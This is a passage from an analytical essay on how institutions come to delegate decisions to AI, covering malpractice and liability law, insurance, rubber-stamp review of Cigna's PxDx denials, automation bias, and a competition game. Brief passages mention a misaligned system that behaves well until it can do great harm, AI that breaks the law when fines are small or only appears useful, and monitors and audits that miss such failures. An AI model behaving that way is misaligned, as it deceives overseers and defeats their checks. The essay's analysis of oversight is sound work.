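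Their main precedent is another of Hand's cases, a 1932 ruling that it was negligent to sail a tugboat in the Atlantic without a working radio for storm warnings, although carrying one was not yet customary. A whole trade, he wrote, "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices." Courts were more lenient with doctors, who could usually defend themselves by showing that they had followed their profession's custom. That protection has weakened, and by 2009 almost half of US states judged doctors by what was reasonable instead of by what most doctors did. Courts had also required X-rays for suspected fractures very soon after the technology appeared.

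In states where malpractice courts still defer to medical custom, a doctor who ignores AI is safe from liability until most of her colleagues use it. This could delay the point at which liability pushes doctors to use AI, but custom can change quickly, and hundreds of thousands of American clinicians already consult the AI tool OpenEvidence every month.

A duty to use AI would not in itself require doctors to follow its decisions, but malpractice liability could push them to. Froomkin and colleagues expect a doctor and a machine together to do better than either alone at first, because the two make different mistakes. But a doctor who overrides a system with a much better record than her own takes what they call "a terrible malpractice risk". If she follows the system and it is wrong, she can cite its record in her defense, but if she overrides it and is wrong, the patient's lawyer can cite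 that record against her. She therefore has a strong reason to accept what the AI decides, and the law would in effect have delegated the decision to AI without anyone intending it.

Froomkin and colleagues consider this outcome dangerous. If nearly all the diagnoses in medical databases came from machines, a consistent error might go unnoticed because no doctor would have tried anything else. They want the standard of care to require meaningful participation by a physician, and admit that this would be expensive because hospitals would pay for both the machine and the doctor. Berz, in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, doubts that better statistics alone should create a duty to use AI. In her view, the duty arises only when institutions have endorsed a system and doctors have enough information about it to judge when it applies. That would delay the reversal until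 hospitals and professional bodies endorsed the systems and explained them adequately.

### How near the reversal is

In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported results that seem to bring that point close. Its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36 percent with textbooks and online references, and 22 percent without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

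The test is more realistic than a multiple-choice exam. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and eventually commits to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file acts as the patient and the laboratory, revealing a finding only if someone asks for it. A second language model grades the diagnosis, which passes if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the correct one. Microsoft's own physicians checked 112 of these grades and disagreed with five, usually because the model had been too strict.

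The simulation leaves out much of what a court would want to know. If someone orders a test that the real doctors never ran, the model generates a result that fits the rest of the case, so that a missing result can't serve as a hint. But this model has access to the final diagnosis, so its results may be less misleading than real ones. The journal's cases also involve patients with illnesses worth publishing, so they give little evidence of how often the system would order needless tests for healthy people. The physicians worked alone, whereas a hospital would refer most of the hard cases to specialists. Nobody was treated, so the study doesn't measure whether patients would live longer. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but hasn't given a start date.

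Other evidence is mixed. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) describes a study in which an older OpenAI model, o1, outperformed physicians on several tasks, including real emergency cases. But HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) reports that models that were good at naming the final diagnosis were worse at listing the plausible alternatives, which doctors need early on. Evidence on patients' health is the scarcest. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that only 0.2 percent of FDA-cleared AI devices had been evaluated for their effect on outcomes such as deaths and readmissions.

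Courts could therefore start requiring AI for a few narrow tasks long before they require it for diagnosis in general. Mammography is the most likely of these, because of the Swedish trial. *AI Reads First* (Blackstone 2026) already uses that trial to argue that radiologists who want AI only for paperwork are keeping it away from the task where the errors occur. A patient's lawyer could make the same argument about a missed cancer. The trial would support a duty to use AI alongside the radiologist when reading mammograms, but not in place of the radiologist.

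### Harm that lawsuits don't reach

Liability deters a firm only up to the amount it can pay. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A firm with assets and insurance worth A, which might cause a loss of L with probability P, expects to pay at most:

P × min(L, A)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer has $2 billion in assets and insurance, and that its system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million a year, of which the developer expects to pay only $200,000. A $10 million safety measure that removed the risk would be well worth the money for society but a bad investment for the developer's shareholders. The developer also has no financial reason to care whether the disaster would cost $1 trillion or $10 trillion.

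Courts sometimes limit a company's liability when too many people are harmed. After the New York blackout of 1977, juries found that the power company Consolidated Edison had been grossly negligent. During the blackout, a 77-year-old man was injured when he fell on the dark stairs of his apartment building. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court refused to let him sue the company, because his landlord was the customer for the electricity in the building's common areas and the judges wanted to keep the company's liability manageable. A utility that let AI run its control room could expect similar protection from lawsuits by some of the people it harmed.

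Lawsuits also fail when victims can't trace the harm to its cause. A patient whose sepsis goes undetected because software raised no alert may never learn that the software existed. Even if her family finds out, they have to show that an earlier alert would probably have saved her. Those responsible can therefore avoid liability more easily for careless decisions about seriously ill people than for an obvious overdose.

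Liability also works poorly when small losses are spread over millions of people, because each loss is less than the cost of a lawsuit. Collective actions can help. In May 2025 the judge in *Mobley* allowed the plaintiff's age-discrimination claim to proceed provisionally on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday told the court that its tools had been used to reject about 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. If the claim succeeds, the damages could be large enough to change how Workday and its rivals build such software, but by then employers will have been using it for years.

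These limits matter more to the catastrophic-risk argument than to ordinary medical practice. The threat of a lawsuit is strongest for a single, visible injury with a solvent defendant, such as a fatal dose in a large hospital, and weakest for a rare failure across many organizations at once, which is the kind of event Christiano describes.

### What insurers will cover

Most firms rely on insurance to pay large damages, so the terms of their policies affect what they are willing to delegate to AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest clause excludes bodily injury and property damage as well as harms such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for some management and professional policies, which applies to any actual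 or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. These clauses don't automatically affect malpractice policies, which hospitals and doctors buy separately.

Insurers worry most about many losses from one cause. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that the industry could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company whose AI had made wrong diagnoses or set wrong prices, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. Insurers therefore have a financial reason to notice the risk of many companies relying on the same model, which product regulators tend to miss. But excluding that risk from a policy only leaves it with the customer. A cautious utility might then decide against using AI, while a start-up with few assets has little to lose by using it uninsured.

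Other insurers now cover AI failures. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays damages and legal costs when an AI tool performs well below its initial level. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 percent at the insurer's assessment to 85 percent, for example, the policy could pay for the resulting claims. The American start-up AIUC ties its insurance for AI agents to an audit against a safety standard that it helped to write. Such policies reward testing and monitoring, as supporters of the normal-technology view would hope. But they also remove a reason to keep a person in charge, because a hospital that can insure against an AI system's mistakes at a known price can treat them as a business expense.

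Governments can also take over the risk that insurers refuse. In 1957 private insurers would not cover the full cost of a major nuclear accident, and power companies would not build reactors without that coverage. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the industry's liability. If a government wanted AI in its power grid or hospitals badly enough, it could limit liability for AI in the same way.

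### Making developers pay for near misses

Some legal scholars want to strengthen liability so that it covers catastrophes. The best-developed proposal is *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University. Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate the victims. He wrote in Noema that an AI system that killed a million people would bankrupt its maker and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the maker would have no financial reason to worry about even greater harm.

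Harvard College (2026) listed the three parts of his remedy when he spoke there in February. Developers would face strict liability, as people who use dynamite or keep tigers already do. They would have to carry more insurance the more dangerous their models' capabilities are. Courts would also award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, after smaller accidents that could have been much worse.

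The punitive damages are meant to make developers pay in advance for catastrophes that they could never pay for afterwards. In a simplified version, suppose that a developer's conduct has a probability q of causing a catastrophe with loss U, and a probability p of causing a smaller accident of a related kind. For the developer to expect to pay for the whole risk, the punitive damages after a smaller accident must be:

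D = (q × U) / p

Suppose an AI system has a 1 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion, and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident. The damages would then be $1 billion for each such accident. The developer can avoid paying by making the accident less likely, but Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that companies might do this without reducing the risk of catastrophe. He would therefore give heavy weight to how closely the two risks are correlated. A court would have to estimate that correlation, as well as the probability and cost of the catastrophe, with almost no data.

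Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil acknowledges two other gaps. Liability handles a catastrophic risk badly if smaller accidents are unlikely to come first, and it can't fairly make one laboratory pay because its progress led rivals to take less care. A misaligned system that behaved well until it could do great harm would be an example of the first gap. For reasons like these, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung regard tort law as a way to fill gaps until there is proper regulation. Weil disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), arguing that liability directly addresses the fact that developers impose risks on others without bearing the cost.

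Weil's proposal departs from existing American law, which, as he points out, usually requires proof of negligence and tightly restricts punitive damages. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that such damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, so a $1 billion punitive award for an accident that caused $1 million in harm would face a constitutional challenge. The proposal would also mainly affect developers. A utility or hospital would pay higher prices for AI, but would still save money by delegating to it if the AI were enough cheaper or safer than its staff.

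## When humans sign off on decisions AI has made

An organization can comply with most of the rules on prescribing, legal work and negligence by having a qualified person approve what an AI system proposes. The law makes that person responsible for the decision but rarely requires them to work out the answer themselves. A hospital can therefore leave all formal authority with its doctors and pharmacists while AI makes more of the decisions in practice, without having to announce the change or ask a regulator for permission.

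### How a reviewer stops deciding

Suppose an AI system proposes 100 doses a day and a hospital pharmacist reviews each one. In an eight-hour day she has almost five minutes per dose, enough to open the patient's record and work out the dose herself. Additional proposals cost the hospital almost nothing, so it extends the system to more wards, and she now receives 1,000 a day, which leaves 29 seconds for each. She can still reject any dose, but she no longer has time to work out whether each one is right.

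Her checks would probably become less careful even if her workload stayed the same, because each check prevents less harm as the system improves. If the system errs once in 100 doses, an error costs $10,000, and a check catches 80 percent of errors, each check saves an average of $80, far more than five minutes of a pharmacist's time costs. If a better system errs once in 10,000 doses, the same check saves 80 cents, and a sensible manager would drop it. This reasoning is sound for ordinary errors, but it relies on the system's past record, so the hospital would also stop checking a misaligned system that behaved well until circumstances changed.

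The pharmacist also gets out of practice. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had started using AI to spot polyps during colonoscopies. Across 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, the share in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent before the clinics introduced AI to 22.4 percent afterward. The study was observational, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain part of the fall. According to *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026), recent experiments also show that people can reproduce an AI system's biases even when they later judge alone.

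### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system did not flag. Researchers can isolate the bias by recording a person's own judgment first and then counting how often wrong advice overturns a correct one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes this method in a study of pathologists. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) used it in an earlier experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue images. The researchers reported an automation bias rate of 7 percent, although the AI's advice improved the experts' performance overall.

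Other experiments with doctors found much larger effects. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82 to 46 percent. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all received 20 hours of training in using AI. Both groups diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model, but the researchers inserted errors into one group's advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73 percent and the other 85 percent. The drop on the three affected cases was presumably larger, since the scores cover all six.

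The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct errors when correcting them took extra work or when they held more favorable views of AI.

The evidence is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their own kind of task found much weaker bias or none. The radiologists' results show that expertise doesn't always prevent the bias, but the experiment may overstate it because the radiologists knew that no patient would suffer. It may also understate the bias, because nearly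 a third of the suggestions in the main part of the experiment were wrong. A hospital would never buy such a system, and people may find errors harder to catch when errors are rare.

Better explanations are not a reliable remedy for over-reliance on AI. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were right. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations do help when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, but it takes about as long as working without AI, so an organization that bought the system to save time will be reluctant to do it.

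### What people hand over to chatbots

The largest study outside the laboratory of people giving up their judgment to AI concerns personal decisions. *Who's in Charge* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between December 12 and 19, 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the researchers had one AI model filter out irrelevant conversations and a second rate the rest. More than 95 percent of the second model's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

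The ratings covered three ways a conversation could disempower a user. It could distort their beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgments, or lead them to delegate actions that ought to express personal values, such as breaking up with a partner. Severe potential was most common for distorted beliefs, appearing in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software.

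Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.018 percent of conversations, users had acted in a way that seemed to go against their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then told Claude "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues consider such figures a lower bound, because users who regret a message may never return to say so, and the study could not track users across conversations. They also found that moderate and severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had chosen to rate. They could not tell whether the models, the users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed.

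These low rates don't show that effective delegation is rare, because the study counts reliance on AI only where it threatens a person's beliefs or values, and rates help with technical tasks as harmless. It would not count a grid operator who accepted every switching plan without reading it. Its finding about user ratings is more relevant to institutions. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation, and approval fell below average only where they had acted and showed signs of regret. Customers may therefore reward a system for making decisions for them, at least until something goes wrong.

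### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

American health insurers provide the clearest institutional case. Many states require a doctor employed by the insurer to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PxDx at Cigna, one of the largest insurers. The software checked each test or procedure against a list of the illnesses Cigna would cover it for. If the patient's illness wasn't on the list, the software sent the claim to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said that the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

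Cigna's internal records showed that its doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of more than 70 full-time doctors over those two months. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the same period, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It described PxDx as a way to pay for routine screenings faster.

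If the records are right, people had formal authority over all of these denials, but the software made nearly all of the decisions. Cigna had adopted the software more than a decade earlier, and according to ProPublica it did little more than check a list, so companies can hand over decisions in practice even without advanced AI. The software also made it worthwhile to deny many small claims that Cigna had previously paid because having a doctor review them cost more than the claims were worth. By adding one nerve test to the list, Cigna expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim.

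Appeals are supposed to catch mistakes, but Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. One patient who appealed was a doctor who had been billed $350 for a blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

More recent figures on prior authorization, in which an insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay, include decisions made with and without AI. According to the American Hospital Association's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024*, private Medicare plans for older Americans denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials and won 80.7 percent of those appeals, so insurers reversed about 9 percent of all denials. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps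 Remain* (2026) covers only the largest insurers and is not directly comparable. In 2025, those insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed denials in private Medicare plans, 47 percent in Medicaid plans for people with low incomes, and 43 percent in plans from the federal insurance marketplace.

The original request may have lacked a document, so a reversal doesn't prove that the first decision was careless. People with strong cases are also more likely to appeal. But if even a fifth of the 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed in 2024 were wrong, more than 700,000 mistakes went uncorrected.

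Courts have been slow to establish who made the decisions. In March 2025 a federal judge allowed a class action over Cigna's PxDx system to proceed (NFP, *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed*, 2025). By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the schedule in *Kisting-Leung et al. v. Cigna Corporation* (2026) put the trial in November 2027, more than five years after the denials.

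A similar case against UnitedHealth concerns a more critical decision, how long to pay for nursing care after a hospital stay. The plaintiffs say the company used a program called nH Predict in place of the physicians its policies promised. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. A March 2026 order from the federal district court in Minnesota, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026), cites a Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after it began using the program in 2019. The court has not decided whether the program or the physicians made the decisions.

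Several states have changed their laws in response, but some of the new rules would leave a system like PxDx in place. According to the AMA, Nebraska forbids insurers to use AI as the "sole basis" of a denial, while Texas bars automated systems from making one "wholly or partly". An insurer could argue that a doctor's signature satisfies Nebraska's rule. Oklahoma has considered a bill that would require human review but not necessarily independent judgment, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*. *Can AI Replace Doctors* (2026) explains that Arizona requires a medical director to exercise independent medical judgment. This wording addresses effective delegation directly, but a regulator can enforce it only by finding out how medical directors reach their decisions.

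The federal government now faces the same problem in its own program. In January 2026 Medicare began a pilot called WISeR in six states, in which technology companies use AI to help review requests for more than a dozen procedures. A human clinician must review every denial. But Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that the companies' pay depends on requests that don't lead to a paid claim. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. If patients appealed as rarely as they do in private Medicare plans, a company would keep its payment for at least 88 percent of denials, even if every denial was wrong. Within three months, Medicare's administrators had written to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork or questionable patterns of denials. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights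 group, sued to obtain records of the program. Cohen (2026) writes for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that the records contain reports of harm to patients.

### Who takes the blame

A person who approves decisions without really making them can still be punished for them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

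In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking for the test. The safety driver, whose job was to take over when the software failed, was watching a video on her phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They charged the driver with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had plainly neglected her job, but Uber had left one person to watch for hours over a system that usually needed no help, and federal investigators also faulted the company for failing to guard against the inattention such work produces.

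The moral crumple zone weakens one of the checks on delegating decisions to AI. An employer usually has to pay damages for its employees' negligence, but any loss of a license or prison sentence they receive falls on them personally. If the public and prosecutors are satisfied with blaming a careless reviewer, the company has less reason to ask whether anyone could have done the review properly. The reviewer doesn't always take the blame, though. The patients who objected to PxDx sued Cigna, not the doctors who signed the letters.

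### Control without approving every action

Narayanan and Kapoor would accept much of this argument. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that when a person must approve every action, usually either that person ends up "acting as a rubber stamp" or the system loses to a less safe rival. They consider this an extreme form of oversight and expect most human control to take other forms.

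Their alternatives come largely from engineering. Auditors assess a system before release and periodically afterward. Monitors watch it run and step in when it behaves unexpectedly. Fail-safes put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers halt it when it crosses a threshold, as stock exchanges have done with trading since the Flash Crash of 2010. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access its task requires. Designers can also make its actions reversible, or have it refer uncertain cases to a person.

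Narayanan and Kapoor point to a precedent for the change in human work that this implies. Most jobs were manual before the Industrial Revolution, while factory workers today spend much of their time monitoring, programming and repairing machines. Nuclear reactors already rely on narrow automated tools for anything that happens too fast for people, who keep control of the plant as a whole. Few people would say that these workers have lost control of their machines just because they don't approve each movement.

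This is a strong reply to the claim that human control must fail once people stop approving individual decisions. But accepting it means accepting part of the delegation forecast, because an AI system that acts within limits and under audit still makes decisions that no person makes case by case. On the normal-technology view, such delegation may still happen, but it will be safe.

Controls are most likely to preserve real authority if they need no extra attention as the number of decisions grows. An infusion pump that can't exceed a maximum dose protects the millionth patient as well as the first. The people who set the maximum no longer decide each dose, but they keep authority over the worst outcome. Limits on access work the same way, provided managers don't loosen them whenever they get in the way of the work. Fail-safes are harder to rely on in some critical functions because there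 may be no safe state. A train can stop, but a hospital that switches off the system running its wards needs staff who can still do the work by hand.

Audits also scale well. To estimate the share of wrong denials to within three percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, an insurer needs independent doctors to review about 1,070 randomly chosen cases. At 15 minutes each, that takes about 270 hours, whether the insurer issued 300,000 denials or 30 million. But audits are likely to miss rare errors. If one decision in 100,000 is disastrous, a sample this size has only about a 1 percent chance of including one. Audits also come late. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), any oversight in which people set objectives and review overall results has this problem, because harm to individuals takes time to show up.

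Monitoring and reversibility fail more easily because both depend on someone noticing a problem. A person who monitors a reliable system for months is in much the same position as Uber's safety driver. AI can do the monitoring instead, but if it is built on the same model as the system it monitors, it may miss the same errors. Insurers can reverse a denial at any time, but most denials stand because nobody appeals.

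Narayanan and Kapoor's commercial argument, that badly controlled AI won't be worth buying, holds only when the buyer is harmed by the AI's errors. Cigna's patients bore most of the cost of wrong denials, and a former executive estimated that PxDx had saved the company billions of dollars. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize this kind of market failure in their discussion of safety races and want regulation to correct it. That requires regulators who can tell whether a person actually reviewed a decision or only signed it.

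A regulator could test an insurer's doctors by planting errors among the denials they review, and a hospital could test its own doctors the same way. If 100 wrong denials were mixed into 10,000 ordinary ones, doctors who caught 90 of them would clearly be deciding something, while doctors who caught five would not. The test also has to count the correct denials they rejected, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. For this reason, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* says over-reliance and under-reliance must be measured together. For monitoring and fail-safes, better evidence would come from unannounced drills in which staff had to notice a fault, stop the system and do its work themselves.

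Public figures can't replace these tests. KFF notes that insurers don't have to report how many appeals they received or why they reversed a denial. The records that the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce would reveal more, including how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care and what its internal AI review board said about nH Predict, but it took a lawsuit to get them. Most companies have little reason to collect such evidence voluntarily, since testing takes staff time and customers can't easily tell a company that passed from one that never ran the test.

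## Competitive pressure on firms and governments

Any limit on delegating decisions to AI puts the organization that accepts it at some disadvantage. A hospital that has a pharmacist work out each dose pays her salary, while a rival that lets software set the doses avoids that expense. Writers who expect wide delegation argue that competition will therefore weaken these limits. They expect organizations that keep people deciding to be slower and more expensive, and to have to delegate too or fall behind their competitors.

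### Why rivals might force the handover

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose to firms that don't, partly because human expertise is more expensive. A human expert needs years of training, but a firm can copy an AI system for the cost of running it. Employers must also follow rules on wages and workplace safety and pay taxes on labor, few of which apply to software. In the United States, an employer pays a payroll tax of 7.65 percent on most wages and nothing comparable on an AI system's work. As firms come to expect automation, they also spend less on training people. A hospital that wanted to keep employing pharmacists might then struggle to find any.

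Companies need the FDA's permission to sell software that reads medical scans, so Kulveit and colleagues exaggerate when they write that AI currently operates in a "regulatory vacuum". But their argument would still hold if the existing rules were too weak to outweigh the savings from using AI.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks reaches a similar conclusion in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) by treating AI systems as a population under natural selection. Selection requires variation, resemblance between generations, and differences in how widely each variant spreads. Firms create these conditions when they try different AI systems, copy the successful ones and drop the rest. In his scenario, people check the systems' work carefully at first, and firms remove the checks after months or years without a correction. He writes that companies and countries that resist "will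 simply be outcompeted". Competition also pushes firms toward less scrupulous systems. A system that breaks the law whenever the fine is smaller than the profit has more options than one that never breaks it, so it will generally earn more.

In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks drew an extreme conclusion from verbal arguments alone. He asked for a formal model in which people choose the AI systems that please them and use contracts to control what those systems do. Even a simple model helps show when the argument from competition works.

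### A game between two insurers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two health insurers of equal size must each choose whether people or AI will decide claims. An insurer that delegates to AI saves s = $4 million a year in salaries. If its rival does not delegate, the insurer can also undercut the rival's prices and take customers worth g = $6 million a year in profit. But an insurer that delegates faces an expected penalty of f = $5 million a year, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. The table shows the change in one insurer's profit, in millions of dollars a year, compared with neither delegating.

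| | Rival keeps people deciding | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer keeps people deciding | 0 | −6 |
| Insurer delegates | 4 + 6 − 5 = 5 | 4 − 5 = −1 |

The insurer does better by delegating whatever its rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both delegate, and each ends up $1 million a year worse off than if neither had. In general, delegating earns s + g − f instead of 0 against a rival that keeps people, and s − f instead of −g against a rival that delegates. Both comparisons favor delegation under the same condition:

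s + g > f

Here the race continues as long as the expected penalty is below $10 million. If regulators raise it to $12 million, an insurer that delegates alone loses $2 million. An insurer whose rival delegates loses $8 million if it follows and $6 million if it doesn't, so neither insurer delegates.

The size of the penalty also affects whether the insurers want a rule against delegating. If the penalty is between $4 million and $10 million, both would welcome a rule that applied to them both. If it is below $4 million, both profit when both delegate, and only their patients have a reason to ask for a rule.

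Cowen's point about choice is reflected in g. If customers disliked having software judge their claims, an insurer that delegated would lose sales, and g would be negative. If g were −$6 million, delegation wouldn't pay even without a penalty. Hendrycks's partial answer is that a system can spread by only appearing useful. Patients rarely appeal a denial and can't easily tell a careful insurer from a careless one, so they may choose the cheaper policy.

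The argument from competition therefore holds only if penalties are too low, too late or avoidable. If a regulator catches one offender in ten, the fine must exceed $100 million for the expected penalty to exceed $10 million. A $12 million penalty due in five years is worth about $7.5 million today at 10 percent interest, so the insurers would still delegate. If an insurer can move its claims department out of the regulator's reach for $3 million a year, no penalty can cost it more than that.

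Better AI can also make a penalty that used to work too small to deter firms. Suppose a new model raises the saving in salaries from $4 million to $9 million. The threshold for deterrence rises to $15 million, and the $12 million penalty no longer deters anyone. Growth in capability would then have weakened a brake outside the AI, contrary to the objection's premise that such brakes hold however fast capabilities grow. Regulators can raise the penalty again, but they have to keep raising it as fast as the savings grow.

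The same condition shows where competition exerts little pressure. An electricity network usually has no rival in its own region, so g is close to zero. Officials who set its prices tend to pass lasting savings on to customers, which makes s small too. Courts and air traffic control don't compete for customers. Competition is therefore a good reason to expect insurers, freight companies and traders to delegate, but a poor reason to expect delegation of several functions whose failure would be among the most dangerous.

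### Races that regulation ended

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that companies have long raced to cut corners on safety, and that governments know how to stop them. They cite American garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mines and early aviation. In each case, companies could leave others to bear the cost of accidents, and customers and workers couldn't judge the danger. The companies stopped cutting corners once regulation made them pay for their carelessness. Governments can do this by inspecting how a company works, making it liable for harm, or requiring labels and certificates that help buyers judge safety.

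Hendrycks recommends much the same remedy. He wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aviation, where officials approve new designs before they enter service. He notes that US deaths in commercial aviation fell by 95 percent in 20 years, but he points out that aviation rules "are written in blood" and wants rules for AI in place before accidents happen.

The older examples show why the timing worries him. Steamboats were running on the Mississippi by 1811. Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838 and an effective one only in 1852, by which time exploding boilers had killed more than 2,000 people. New York rewrote its factory laws after a 1911 fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist Company killed 146 workers. Regulation ended these races late, and the country could withstand the delay because each accident was small enough to survive and learn from. This record is much less reassuring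 about a failure that strikes many organizations at once.

### Driverless cars

Narayanan and Kapoor's main modern example is the driverless car, a clear case of formal delegation in a task where mistakes can kill people. In April 2025 they compared four companies. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had expanded cautiously and had the best safety results. Cruise, owned by General Motors, had been more aggressive and less safe. Critics often accused Tesla of using its customers as testers, and Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety. The safer companies had done better commercially, and Narayanan and Kapoor think safety was part of the reason.

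What happened to Cruise supports these objections. In October 2023 one of its cars in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. That month California suspended Cruise's permits to deploy driverless cars and to test them without a human operator, according to a California State Assembly document. Cruise was fined only about $2 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on the company. Losing permission to operate was a far larger penalty, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, less than three years after one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, and now offers rides in other companies' driverless cars.

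Tesla is a harder case. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered it to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance software. But in June it had started a robotaxi service in Texas, which didn't then require a special state permit. According to the same California document, Waymo is the only autonomous-vehicle company with a deployment permit in that state, so Tesla entered the market where the rules were looser. Four companies are also too few to establish that safety causes success, and Waymo had an earlier start than the others and a very rich parent.

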